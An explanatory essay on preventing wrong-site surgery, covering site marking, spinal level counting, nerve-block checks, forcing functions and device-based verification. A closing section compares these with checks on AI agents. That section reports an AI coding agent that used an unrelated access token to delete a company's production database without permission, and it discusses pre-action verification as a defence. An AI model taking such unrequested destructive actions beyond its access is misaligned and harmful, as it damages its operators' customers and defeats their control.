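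A clear mark in an unexpected place can lead a surgeon to assume the wrong procedure. *Surgical safety update*, from the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh (RCSEd), describes a trainee who saw a mark on a child's upper abdomen with no procedure named, assumed the operation was a hernia repair there, and cut at the mark. The consultant came in just afterwards, noticed the error and did the correct operation.

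Marks often disappear before the incision. In the Indian survey, 19% of patients had no mark. The mark was visible in 63.2% of patients before staff cleaned the skin and in 46.5% afterwards, so about four in ten marked patients had no visible mark when the surgeon was ready to cut.

*Assessing clarity and erasability of commercially available pens for surgical site marking* explains that most marker inks dissolve in alcohol, which many skin-cleaning solutions contain. In *Visibility of Surgical Site Marking After Preoperative Skin Preparation*, ten surgeons tried to read initials on cleaned skin. They could read them well enough for a time-out in 92 of 100 cases after cleaning with DuraPrep, but in only 58 of 100 after ChloraPrep. A hospital that changes its solution to reduce infections could weaken its site marks without realising, so it should first test its pens with the new solution.

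Wet ink can also transfer to the other leg if the two touch. Initials have one advantage here over the arrow that CPOC prefers, because they transfer backwards, while a transferred arrow looks like a real one. Some surgeons write on a dressing, and the mark is lost when the dressing comes off. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, theatre staff asked a surgeon to mark the skin instead, and the surgeon berated them in front of the patient.

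Drapes and repositioning can hide a legible mark. *Surgeon or nurse should mark the operative site* describes a Florida patient who needed surgery on one heel. The surgeon signed the correct foot, but staff then turned the patient face down, which put the other heel on that side of the table. Drapes covered the signature, and the surgeon operated on the wrong foot. A signature next to the planned incision might have prevented this.

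### Marks made by someone else

Surgeons are often still operating when the next patient needs a mark. *Should nurses be allowed to perform the pre-operative surgical site marking* (Schäfli-Thurnherr, Biegger and colleagues, 2017) tested one solution at a Swiss hospital, where trained nurses marked patients for the surgeon. The hospital reported no wrong-site surgery in almost three years, which proves little because a single hospital could easily go that long without a case. A reply in the same journal, *Surgeons, sign your site!*, called the study "very disturbing" and argued that it missed the point of having the surgeon sign. The objection is strong, because a surgeon who delegates the mark may not see the patient awake.

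The surgeon's own mark can also be wrong. In one of Clarke's cases, an eye surgeon wrote initials above the right eye of a patient who had come in for a hysterectomy. Staff told the surgeon, and the initials were removed before any harm was done.

Patients do not reliably mark their own surgical sites. *Patient Involvement in Surgical Site Marking*, from Becker's ASC, describes a study that asked 200 orthopaedic patients to write "YES" on the site. Only 68.2% complied, slightly more than the 60% who marked correctly in the earlier foot and ankle study. Among patients whose main language was not English, 49% complied. Neither study compared error rates with and without patients' marks. AORN's *6 Steps to Site Marking Success* reports that some cataract patients marked the wrong eye when using a mirror.

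Low compliance also makes the marks on other patients less useful. If a third of patients arrived in theatre unmarked, staff would get used to unmarked skin and stop treating it as a warning.

### A German system for hidden organs

Ear, nose and throat surgeons often operate on organs they cannot mark, such as tonsils and vocal folds. *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery* (Rohrmeier, Abudan Al-Masry and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that a German clinic developed for these operations. A doctor draws a thick dot on the skin as close to the organ as possible and labels one of the patient's shoulders with an abbreviation for the operation, such as "TE" for removing the tonsils or "TO" for removing part of them. The ink is green because a black dot could be mistaken for a mole. For skin tumours, the doctor also writes how many there are.

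The abbreviation improves on an ordinary mark, which shows the site but not the procedure. However, it works better for some operations than others. "OHR", German for "ear", covers cochlear implants, surgery on the stapes bone and the pinning back of protruding ears. If a surgeon confused two of these, the abbreviation on the shoulder would not reveal the mistake.

The researchers surveyed 248 patients, 12 surgeons and 27 other staff. Of the patients, 96% found the marking useful and 52% said it made them less afraid of the operation. All the staff found it workable. But the researchers did not measure errors, so we can't tell from the survey whether the system prevents any.

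The surveys also suggest that staff did not always follow the system. Patients were supposed to be marked before they entered theatre, yet half of the surgeons in the second survey said they had marked patients in theatre. Only seven of the 12 said they checked the mark before cutting. About one in nine patients said they had not confirmed the procedure and side with the doctor before the doctor marked them.

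### Counting vertebrae

A mark on the back shows roughly where the surgeon will cut, but not which vertebra lies underneath. Finding the level by touch is unreliable, according to *Unusual spine anatomy contributing to wrong level spine surgery*. So during the operation, the surgeon usually places a metal marker, such as a needle, at one vertebra, takes an X-ray and counts from a landmark. In the lower back, the landmark is usually the sacrum, the fused bone at the base of the spine. Most people have five lumbar vertebrae above it, numbered L1 to L5 from the top, so the lowest should be L5.

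This count fails if the patient has an unusual number of vertebrae, even when everyone counts correctly. Suppose a man has six lumbar vertebrae, and a radiologist who counted down from his neck reports a damaged disc between L4 and L5. The surgeon counts up from the sacrum and assumes the lowest lumbar vertebra is L5, though it is L6, and so opens the disc between L5 and L6, one level too low.

About 5.5% of the healthy Chinese volunteers in *Rate of presence of 11 thoracic vertebrae and 6 lumbar vertebrae* had a sixth lumbar vertebra. The researchers' spinal centre had performed more than 5,000 operations, one of them at the wrong level, on a patient with this variation. In some series they cite, unusual numbers of vertebrae accounted for 40% to 71% of wrong-level disc operations.

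Some people have a transitional vertebra, which has features of both the lumbar spine and the sacrum, so two doctors may number it differently. *Preprocedural Imaging Review Before Performing Epidural Steroid Injections* reports a prevalence of 10% to 29%.

The most reliable way to number the vertebrae is to count down from the top on images of the whole spine, but *Reliability of the L3 Transverse Process as a Landmark* notes that routine lumbar scans often don't reach that far. *Incidence of numerical variants and transitional lumbosacral vertebrae on whole-spine MRI* points out that a lumbar scan can also look entirely normal in someone with an extra or missing vertebra. If no whole-spine image exists, the surgeon can match the shapes of the bones on the X-ray in theatre to those on the earlier scan, instead of relying on the vertebra number in the report.

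The X-ray check can go wrong even with ordinary anatomy. The shoulders cast shadows over the upper spine, and the image is less clear in heavier patients. Surgeons can also read the X-ray correctly and then operate on the wrong vertebra. In *6 tips to avoid wrong site surgery*, Clarke describes surgeons who see that the marker is one vertebra too high, decide to go one lower without moving it, and go two lower instead. Moving the marker and taking another X-ray would catch this error.

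Pennsylvania does not count it as a wrong-site procedure if a surgeon moves to the correct spinal level after the recommended X-ray, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. This is sensible, since surgeons should not be penalised for a check that worked. Still, the state's wrong-level spinal reports rose from 19 in the first three years of reporting to 23 in 2011–2014, while wrong-site reports overall fell by 24%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but spinal surgery shows no sign of the improvement seen in knee surgery, where reports fell from 11 to two.

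### Teeth

Dentists do not normally mark teeth, so they depend on the tooth's number, and more than one numbering system is in use. In the international system, the first digit gives the quarter of the mouth and the second gives the tooth's position, counted outwards from the middle, so tooth 14 is the upper right first premolar. Most American dentists number adult teeth from 1 to 32, starting with the upper right wisdom tooth, so tooth 14 is the upper left first molar. A dentist who reads a referral in the wrong system could take out a tooth on the wrong side of the mouth. Dentists can also miscount when a tooth is missing and its neighbours have moved into the gap.

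The risk of removing the wrong tooth is especially high in extractions for orthodontic treatment. An orthodontist may ask a dentist to remove healthy premolars to make room for crowded teeth. A badly decayed tooth often hurts and usually shows damage on an X-ray, which helps the dentist check that it is the tooth named in the referral letter, but a healthy premolar doesn't hurt and looks much like the premolar next to it.

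In place of a site mark, the dentist and an assistant can read the orthodontist's letter separately, name the tooth in words and count along the row together before the dentist picks up the forceps. This check can catch a misread number but not a letter that names the wrong premolar, so a dentist with any doubt about the plan has to ring the orthodontist.

### Organs reached through a natural opening

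A ureter is the tube that drains urine from a kidney into the bladder. To put a stent in one, a urologist passes a camera through the urethra into the bladder, where both ureters open a short distance apart. The camera can't show a mark on the patient's side. The patient also lies facing the urologist, so the left ureter is on the urologist's right.

Draft advice from Pennsylvania, quoted in Patient Safety Solutions' *Ensuring Safe Site Surgery* (2021), recommended confirming the ureter by imaging during the procedure. This is one option for the written alternative that the Joint Commission requires. An X-ray can show which ureter the surgeon has entered, if the image isn't reversed. It may not show which kidney needs treatment, so the team also needs the original scan on display.

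Boston Children's Hospital developed a paper form with a diagram of the body on which the surgeon initials the site, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Wrong Site Surgery and Difficult to Mark Sites* (2019). The form can cover any organ, but unlike ink on skin, it can end up in the wrong patient's notes. If the figure is drawn facing the reader, its left side is also on the reader's right, which can lead to the left-right confusion the form is meant to prevent.

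### Healed skin biopsies

Ink works well on skin if the surgeon knows which spot to mark, but after a biopsy the spot can be surprisingly hard to find. A doctor who suspects skin cancer may remove most of the visible growth as a sample, and weeks can pass while the patient waits for the laboratory result and then surgery. By then the wound may have healed so well that nobody can tell it from older scars nearby. If it is on the patient's back, the patient may never have seen it. The surgeon and the patient can then agree on the wrong spot, which will look like the confirmed site once it is marked.

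The best substitute is a photograph from the day of the biopsy. It should include a landmark, such as the ear or the navel, and the notes should give the site's distance from it. A close-up shows the mole but not where on the body it was. But the doctor has to take the photograph before anyone knows whether the patient will need surgery, and then get it to a surgeon who may work elsewhere.

### Why nerve blocks are prone to error

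Anaesthetists usually give a nerve block before the surgical team's main time-out, often in a separate room, and the surgeon's mark may be out of sight. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives the example of a mark on the foot, which does not help an anaesthetist injecting near the sciatic nerve at the buttock. Staff may also have to turn the patient over, which puts the left leg where the right one was. French, Bedforth and Townsley (2020), in *SBYB Supporting Info*, add that the risk of a wrong-side block is higher when someone who gives blocks less regularly, such as a trainee or a locum, does the procedure.

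HSIB's *Administering a wrong site nerve block*, a report by England's healthcare safety investigators, describes a case in which several of these problems combined. Mr Awcock, aged 69, needed surgery on his right ankle and was due to have two nerve blocks in his right leg. The team checked the side, and a trainee gave the first block behind the knee while Mr Awcock lay awake on his front. Staff then turned him onto his back and gave him a general anaesthetic.

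Mr Awcock's oxygen level began to fall. While the trainee and the anaesthetic assistant worked on his airway, the consultant did the second block without another check and put the needle into the left leg. The assistant came over to push the syringe and noticed the error only after the injection. Mr Awcock came to no harm, and his operation went ahead.

The consultant told investigators that the first block was the difficult one and that, after it went well, "you immediately relax, switch off a little bit". The hospital had no rule on whether a second block needed a second check. Its rules called for blue tape on the block site, but the consultant had decided not to use it. The checklist still recorded the site as marked, so an audit of the forms would have found nothing wrong. The assistant usually ticked that box once someone had asked the question, whatever the answer.

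### "Stop Before You Block" and its successor

The British campaign "Stop Before You Block" began in Nottingham, where a hospital trust found that wrong-side blocks had occurred even when staff did the WHO checklist correctly. It became a national campaign in 2011. The anaesthetist and an assistant were to stop immediately before inserting the needle and check the surgeon's mark and the side of the block.

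The campaign probably achieved little. HSIB found 27 reported wrong-site blocks in 2009 and about 29 in the year to March 2017. Better reporting could have hidden some improvement, but *'Prep, stop, block'* (Haslam, Bedforth and Pandit, 2021) put the rate at between one in 6,250 and one in 7,812 blocks, with no sign of a fall. Its verdict that the campaign "does not seem to have worked" is somewhat more credible because Bedforth had helped to create the campaign.

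The main problem was timing. Hopping, Merry and Pandit (2018), in *Exploring performance of, and attitudes to, Stop- and Mock-Before-You-Block*, surveyed 208 anaesthetists. More than 90% said they stopped to check, according to HSIB, but 41% did so too early for the check to be useful. Many treated the WHO sign-in as the stop, although it could come 30 to 45 minutes before the block, according to SALG's *Stop Before You Block*. SALG, the Safe Anaesthesia Liaison Group, is the body that designed the replacement, "Prep, Stop, Block", in 2021. It has three steps:

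- **Prep.** The anaesthetist prepares the drugs, the patient and the skin, then hands the tray with the needle and syringe to the assistant.
- **Stop.** The anaesthetist announces that preparation is complete. Together they look at the surgeon's mark and say the side aloud, and the assistant checks it against the consent form.
- **Block.** The assistant hands back the tray and the anaesthetist gives the block at once. After any delay, the tray goes back to the assistant and they check again.

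If Mr Awcock's team had followed these steps, the consultant could not have started the second block alone, because the assistant would have been holding the needle. But the steps depend on an assistant who is free to help and willing to insist on them.

UK hospitals have adopted "Prep, Stop, Block" unevenly. Lavin, Johnston and Jordan (2023), in *Assessment of the RCoA Quality Network*, received replies covering 62 hospitals, of which 63% used it and 24% used neither scheme. None of the seven Scottish hospitals had adopted "Prep, Stop, Block". No study seems to have measured its effect on errors, and England's yearly count of wrong-site blocks has barely changed since 2022/23. To show that it halved an error rate of one in 6,250, a study would need roughly 290,000 blocks with the procedure and as many without it.

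Some American hospitals report better results from similar changes. *Fewer Wrong-Site Peripheral Nerve Blocks Following Updates to Anesthesia Time-Out Policy* (2021) describes a hospital that had used a time-out for nerve blocks since 2003. From 2007, only the nurse could handle the needles until the time-out was over, and the nurse had to stay at the bedside until the block began. *Preprocedural checklist for regional anesthesia* describes a checklist written for blocks. Clarke surveyed Pennsylvania facilities, found 29 that had started to require a separate mark for the block, and compared equal periods before and after each change.

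| Change | Wrong-site blocks before | Wrong-site blocks after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse holds the needles until the time-out is over | 1.10 per 10,000 | 0.24 per 10,000 |
| Checklist for blocks | 4 in 10,123 | 0 in 35,890 |
| Separate mark for the block | 12 | 3 |

None of these studies had a comparison group, and the changes may have followed an unlucky run of errors, as with Manchester's dental checklist. The checklist result is the hardest to attribute to chance. If the error rate had never changed, the probability of all four errors falling in the earlier, shorter period would be about 0.2%. But other changes over those eight years could explain the result.

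The Pennsylvania result conflicts with British advice. Haslam and colleagues tell hospitals not to add a second mark when the surgeon has already made one, because extra marks have led to wrong-side blocks. Some British hospitals put a sticker on the leg to be blocked and others on the leg to leave alone, so a trainee who changed hospitals could take it to mean the opposite. Clarke recommends a mark that is clearly different from the surgeon's and hidden from view during the operation, and found no case of a surgeon confusing the two. The trouble in Britain seems to have come more from inconsistent marking than from the extra mark itself. A hospital that can keep to one convention may well benefit from Clarke's approach, but a single mark is safer where staff rotate between hospitals with different conventions.

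Nerve blocks close to the spine need more than the surgeon's mark. The mark may be clearly on one side, but only the ultrasound shows which side the needle will enter, so an assistant who cannot read ultrasound cannot check the side. Haslam and colleagues suggest drawing the anatomy on the skin so that the assistant can see which side of the midline the needle is on.

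## Which safeguards rely less on attention?

Most of the checks described so far depend on someone paying attention at the right moment. Safety engineers give a higher rank to safeguards that still work when people are tired, hurried or mistaken.

### From reminders to forcing functions

*Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* (Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues, 2020) describes a ranking of safeguards that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices introduced in 1999. Training, rules and checklists are near the bottom because people can forget or ignore them. Standardisation and computer systems rank higher. The highest-ranked safeguards are forcing functions, which make the next step impossible until somebody has done the check.

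| Type of safeguard | Everyday example | Example for Joan Pardoe's knee |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | A microwave oven that won't start with its door open | A nurse keeps the scalpel blade until the time-out is over |
| Standardisation or computerisation | A car that beeps when the driver forgets the seat belt | Software compares the booking with the consent form |
| Training, rules and checklists | A sign telling drivers to slow down | The team reads the consent form aloud |

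The hierarchy of controls, a similar ranking from workplace safety, puts removing the hazard at the top. A hospital can prevent mix-ups with concentrated potassium by keeping it out of clinical areas. That approach would not work in Pardoe's case, because the healthy knee comes into theatre with the patient. The spoken checklist counts as an "administrative" control in this ranking, below engineered barriers.

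Both rankings are rules of thumb, and a safeguard near the top can still fail. Syringes for oral medicine, for example, do not fit intravenous lines. HSIB's *Never events: analysis of HSIB's national investigations* (2021) describes a case in which an oral syringe would not connect, so staff transferred the medicine to a syringe that would.

How well a forcing function works also depends on what releases it. A microwave's door switch detects an open door directly, but a nurse holding back the blade responds only to the announcement that the time-out is over. The rule can make the team hold a time-out but can't make them pay attention, so if they recite "left knee" while looking at Pardoe's right leg, the nurse will still hand over the blade.

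### England's search for stronger barriers

HSIB analysed ten of its own investigations into Never Events, including a wrong-side nerve block, a wrong tooth and an operation on the wrong patient. The ten covered seven of the 15 listed types, and those seven accounted for more than 96% of the Never Events recorded in 2018/19. HSIB found no strong, systemic barrier against any of them. Most of the existing barriers relied on people's behaviour and took effect only just before the error.

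HSIB recommended taking these events off the list and asked the NHS to commission work on stronger barriers. NHS England replied that it had nothing to commission because it was not aware of any significantly stronger barriers. That was a rather passive answer, since HSIB had suggested some candidates, such as scanning artificial joints before surgeons insert them. Scanning is more promising for preventing wrong implants than wrong-site surgery, because it relies on the computer-readable labels that come with implants.

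RWK Goodman, a law firm that represents injured patients, called HSIB's conclusion "defeatist" in *The latest HSIB report* (2021). It argued that staff can prevent these events by checking what they are doing, which should be second nature. But habit is part of the problem. In the Mainz experiment, teams completed every item of the time-out and still missed nearly half of the planted errors.

From February to May 2024, NHS England asked the public and health workers what to do with the Never Events framework. It received 864 responses, according to its *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*.

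| Option | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the framework as it is | 70 | 8% |
| Abolish the framework and the list | 152 | 18% |
| Keep only events with strong barriers on the list | 224 | 26% |
| Design a new system that does not require every event to be "wholly preventable" | 418 | 48% |

The 26% may overstate support for a shorter list. Of the 109 people who explained that choice, ten would accept a shorter list only if it kept events from their own specialty, such as surgery, but the option they chose would have removed those events.

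HSIB's successor now prefers to abolish the framework, arguing that even events with system-focused controls may not be fully preventable. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, had also called for changes to the list but now supports a new system. So do the Patients Association and the respondents who described themselves as patients or members of the public.

People who wanted to keep the framework mostly argued that the public could not hold hospitals to account without it. Some members of the consultation's focus groups also said the list helps them get money for equipment and improvement projects. Keeping the current definition would also make it easier to compare future counts with past ones.

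Accountability is a good reason to keep publishing the counts, since a patient may reasonably want to know how often a local hospital operates on the wrong knee, whether or not a strong barrier exists. But NHS England could publish them without calling the events wholly preventable.

NHS England announced the outcome on 16 September 2025. It chose to explore a new system and began a "discovery phase" to test alternatives, which it aimed to complete within six months. In August 2026, it was still describing that phase alongside its Never Events figures. No replacement seems to have appeared since, so the old framework remains in force.

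### What NatSSIPs 2 changed

The first National Safety Standards for Invasive Procedures, published in 2015, set out the main steps and left each hospital to write its own detailed version. HSIB found that this allowed too much variation. In a 2018 survey, only 67% of the organisations that replied had written local standards.

CPOC published the second edition, NatSSIPs 2, in January 2023. It is mandatory and incorporates the WHO checklist, according to CPOC's short guide, *NatSSIPs – why is it so important and what can you do?* The new edition has eight steps:

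1. consent, verification of the procedure and site marking;
2. a team briefing;
3. sign-in;
4. time-out;
5. implant checks, where relevant;
6. a count of items that could be left inside the patient;
7. sign-out;
8. a handover and debriefing.

The most important change is that the number of checks now depends on the risk. Hospitals divide procedures into major and minor, and staff can combine the sign-in and time-out for minor ones. CPOC warns that forcing teams to do checks they see as irrelevant is likely to make patients less safe overall. It also advises against repeating identity and paperwork checks just before the sign-in.

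This is sensible, because asking Pardoe for her name a fifth time adds little. But many wrong-site errors in England happen in short procedures, such as removing a skin lesion, where teams will now do fewer checks. CPOC limits this risk by requiring every team, even for a minor procedure, to confirm that the patient's identity, consent, site and any relevant images agree.

NatSSIPs 2 is stricter about how teams do the time-out. Everyone must stop all other activity and give it their full attention. If staff move the patient significantly afterwards, they must recheck the site and procedure. The recheck could catch errors like the wrong-heel operation in Florida.

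CPOC also says that if the consent form conflicts with the surgeon's plan and the patient is already anaesthetised, the team must stop, review the records and scans, and if possible consult senior staff who are not involved in the case. If any doubt remains, they should wake the patient. Waking Pardoe would waste an anaesthetic and a theatre slot, but she could then say which knee hurts.

These rules are clearer than the old ones, but they still depend on people following them. England's yearly count of wrong-site surgeries has stayed roughly level since 2022/23, so any benefit is too small to see in the national figures.

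### Withholding the blade

The simplest forcing function for surgery is to attach the blade to the scalpel handle only after the time-out. A Pennsylvania hospital decided on this rule after a surgeon started operating on the wrong hand before the time-out. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that the rule adds no steps, cost or delay, because it only changes the order of things staff already do.

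The rule is weaker than a mechanical lock because a technician can still attach the blade early out of habit. Another Pennsylvania hospital reported a near miss after it introduced the same rule without telling all its staff.

The blade rule can prevent only errors caused by the team skipping the time-out or the surgeon starting too soon. In most of Clarke's hand cases that mentioned a time-out, the team had already finished it, so the surgeon would have received the blade anyway. The rule also doesn't cover injections, although a nurse can hold back a needle in the same way, as some hospitals require for nerve blocks.

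Holding the blade also gives junior staff some power. AORN's *Communication Is Key for All Situations* advises nurses and technicians not to hand over the blade if they doubt that it is safe to proceed. Keeping hold of it may be easier than telling a surgeon to stop, but it still takes courage when the surgeon is holding out a hand.

Some hospitals use software to enforce the time-out. OR Manager summarises a study of an electronic system that displayed the checklist on large screens in theatre. Staff had to complete the time-out in the patient's electronic record before they could record the incision. There were two wrong surgeries in 253,838 procedures before the change and none in 243,939 afterwards. If the error rate had not changed, there would still be about a 26% chance of both errors falling in the earlier period, so the result is weak evidence of a benefit. The system also only prevents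 staff from recording the incision, so a surgeon could presumably still make it before the time-out is complete.

### StartBox

StartBox is a commercial system that withholds the blade and uses a recording of the original plan. In the clinic, the surgeon uses a phone app to record a description of the operation, including the side, while talking to the patient. Hospital staff compare the booking with this recording. They scan the patient's wristband to link it to a sealed kit of scalpel blades. The kit is lavender for the left side, rose for the right and grey if there is no side.

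Staff play the recording before the patient goes into theatre and again just before the time-out. Anyone who notices a discrepancy can register a "No Go" in the app, and the team must resolve it before starting. The surgeon receives the blades only after the team has completed and recorded the time-out.

Gloystein and colleagues report on 487 orthopaedic procedures by 11 surgeons at six sites. More than two-thirds were spinal operations. Staff registered 17 No Gos, which the researchers count as near misses, and there were no wrong-site operations.

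| What the No Go concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Patient's details | 6 |
| Side | 5 |
| Description of the procedure | 4 |
| Site | 2 |

One patient needed a right knee replacement, but the clinic had booked the left knee and the patient had signed a consent form for the left. Staff noticed the conflict on the day of surgery and postponed the operation. Another patient listened to the recording and realised that it described a spinal fusion, while the consent form described the removal of a disc. The recordings helped expose both consent-form errors, which a time-out that relied on the forms alone could have missed.

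The absence of wrong-site operations is weak evidence that StartBox prevents them. Even at the highest published error rate, 4.5 per 10,000, only 0.2 wrong-site operations would be expected in 487 procedures without StartBox. The study also had no control group, so it cannot show how many of the 17 discrepancies the hospitals' usual checks would have caught. Gloystein and colleagues accept that standard protocols could have dealt with them. Some No Gos, such as those about a wrong date of birth, might never have led to the wrong operation.

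The study also doesn't show that withholding the blade helped. Nurses in the preparation area registered nine of the No Gos and clinic schedulers another three, so staff found at least 12 of the 17 before the patient reached theatre. The recording and the earlier checks probably account for most of the benefit, and a hospital could adopt both without buying special blades.

Four of the five researchers declared a financial interest. Three own shares in the company and the fourth consults for it. The favourable comments they collected from users are therefore poor evidence, and an independent trial would be much more convincing.

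### Cameras in a Japanese eye hospital

A camera can check the patient without relying on what the team says. Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan developed an AI system for eye surgery that runs on a tablet in each operating room. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) compared about 18,800 operations from before the hospital introduced the system with about 18,800 from afterwards.

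A nurse photographs the patient's face at the theatre door, and the software compares the photograph with an earlier one. Inside, the nurse photographs the surgical drape so that the software can check which eye it leaves exposed. Finally, the nurse photographs the packaging of any artificial lens. The three checks take about 23 seconds in total.

The system caught 30 near misses, of which 26 involved the wrong lens and four involved a drape over the wrong eye. Staff had reported nine near misses in the earlier period. Some of the increase probably comes from better recording, since the software automatically logged the near misses it caught, while the earlier count depended on people filing reports.

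Actual errors rose from one to five, though chance could explain the increase. Staff had not used the system in four of the five cases:

- In two cases, surgeons implanted a lens meant for another patient. The software had not yet learned to recognise those lenses, and the three people at each time-out missed the mistake.
- In one case, the drape exposed the wrong eye, and a doctor injected a steroid into it after a three-person time-out.
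- In one case, a nurse urged a doctor to hold a time-out before a Botox injection. The doctor refused and injected the wrong eye.

In the fifth case, the drape exposed the wrong eye and four people missed it during the time-out. The software worked, and the tablet flagged the mistake repeatedly, but the nurse hesitated to alert the surgeon and had not got the message across after eight attempts, so the surgeon injected anaesthetic into the wrong eye. None of the five patients suffered lasting harm.

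The system warned the nurse, so more accurate software would not have prevented that injection. The nurse then faced the same difficulty as anyone else who notices a surgeon's mistake. An alarm that the whole room can hear might have helped, as might a rule that the nurse keeps the syringe until the tablet confirms the eye.

### Speech recognition and language models

Other tools monitor what the team says during the time-out. *A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises both the words and the speaker, then compares them with the planned operation in the patient's record. If the surgeon says "right eye" when the record lists the left, the system raises an alert. If a nurse gives the correct answer to a question meant for the surgeon, it prompts the team to confirm.

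The system identified the surgical site correctly 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for speech recognition alone. Most of the testing was in simulated operating rooms with scripted conversations. In one set of tests, the system's decisions matched those of human judges only 73.7% of the time. The researchers did not measure whether the system prevents errors or how surgical teams would react to it.

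*Deep learning-driven approach for cataract management*, a 2025 review, describes a simpler smart speaker that achieved 93.5% accuracy in 200 simulated time-outs. The review concludes that the speaker makes wrong-eye errors significantly less likely, but a simulation of the conversation cannot establish this.

A listening device could catch a surgeon who names the wrong knee, but not one who says "left knee" and then cuts the right, as happened in several of the Pennsylvania cases. A camera is better suited to that error. Neither device would help if the record listed the wrong knee.

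Language models may be more useful earlier, when staff prepare the documents. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (2025) describes using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to find left-right errors in radiology reports. It also cites older software that compared the side on an imaging order with the patient's clinical history. A similar tool could compare Pardoe's clinic letter, booking, scan report and consent form days before the operation, while staff have time to ring the surgeon. This is only a proposal, and no study seems to have tested a language model as a final check before an incision. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so reading the documents is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

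AI could also help with errors that arise during the operation. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) uses keyhole gallbladder surgery as its main example. Surgeons sometimes mistake the main bile duct for the smaller one they mean to cut. They are supposed to expose the anatomy fully first, but audits of surgical videos found that they did so properly in only 9% to 16% of operations. Software that watches the video could warn the surgeon before the cut. Mascagni and colleagues describe current work as proof of concept. The software would probably not have saved William Bryan, because his surgeon had switched to open surgery, which doesn't depend on a keyhole camera.

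### Delay, false alarms and misplaced trust

A 23-second delay is small for a planned operation, and StartBox's users reported no technical delays during the time-out. However, CPOC warns that a full set of checks before the most urgent type of caesarean could harm the patient, so any system that withholds a blade needs an override for emergencies. An impatient surgeon could misuse that override. StartBox let surgeons override a No Go, but Gloystein and colleagues do not report how often they did. A hospital could discourage misuse by reviewing every override afterwards.

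False alarms could be a bigger problem because real errors are rare. Shi and colleagues report an alarm rate of about 2.7%. If a device raised a false alarm in 2.7% of correct time-outs, and one time-out in 1,000 contained a real error, the team would hear about 270 false alarms and at most ten real ones in 10,000 operations. After 20 or 30 false alarms, a nurse might well start to dismiss them without looking. The device would need a much lower false alarm rate or a very quick way to check each alarm.

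Staff may also find ways around a device that slows them down. If spare scalpels are within reach, a surgeon does not have to wait for a special kit. A team could play StartBox's recording while unpacking instruments, and the app would still show the step as complete.

The opposite risk is that staff trust the device and stop checking. This might help explain why three people at Tsukazaki missed each of the wrong lenses that the software could not recognise. But they might have missed them anyway, and neither Tabuchi's team nor the StartBox researchers measured how carefully staff looked. Hospitals could test this by planting errors, as the researchers in Mainz did, and including some that the device cannot detect. If teams with the device missed more of those errors than teams without it, the hospital would know that the device was making staff check less carefully.

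## What can checks on AI agents' actions borrow from surgery?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions, such as deleting files or sending payments. Like a surgeon, an agent can perform an action well but on the wrong target, and some of its actions are hard to reverse. Researchers and AI companies have recently tested checks that run just before an agent acts.

### The PocketOS deletion

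PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a login credential that did not match. It searched for a way round the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete data at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the production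 database. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This account fits the facts, but a language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not it describes what led to the command.

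The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The ordinary backups had disappeared along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups, which took about an hour according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). Techzine's earlier report that some of the data could not be recovered is therefore out of date.

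As in wrong-site surgery, the agent carried out a valid command on the wrong target. But nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, whereas Joan Pardoe had asked for an operation. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

Even if the volume had contained only test data, the agent would have deleted it without permission. *Mohr v. Williams*, in which the surgeon decided alone to operate on the other ear, is therefore a closer match than a mix-up between two knees. A check that confirmed only that this was the correct volume would have missed half of the problem, because it also had to confirm that someone wanted a volume deleted.

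### Pre-action verification

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studies "pre-action verification", in which a program inspects an agent's proposed action and either admits or refuses it before it takes effect. To measure how well this works, Althoubi fixes the correct result of each action in advance, as the target. Each attempt then has one of three outcomes:

- a success, where the effect matches the target;
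- a clean failure, where the verifier refuses the action or it does not take effect, so the agent can try again;
- a silent failure, where the action takes effect but the result differs from the target, and no error message appears.

The PocketOS deletion was a silent failure in this sense, at least if the intended target was a test volume. Railway's system reported no error because it processed the deletion as a valid request.

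A verifier could avoid all silent failures by refusing everything, so Althoubi uses two measures:

$$\text{applicability} = \frac{\text{actions admitted and correct}}{\text{all actions}} \qquad \text{safety} = 1 - \frac{\text{silent failures}}{\text{actions admitted}}$$

Suppose an agent proposes 100 edits, and the verifier rejects 10 and admits 90. Of those 90, 88 are correct and two silently change the wrong place. Applicability is 88% (88 of 100), and safety is about 98% (88 of 90). A stricter verifier would usually raise safety and lower applicability.

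Althoubi tested two kinds of action. The first was shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The verifier checked whether each of 9,930 commands was well formed, whether the program it called existed, and whether that program accepted the options given. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. When it gave no verdict on one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7% and it caught just as many errors. The first two checks alone caught half the errors with no false alarms. A check typically took under three thousandths of a second.

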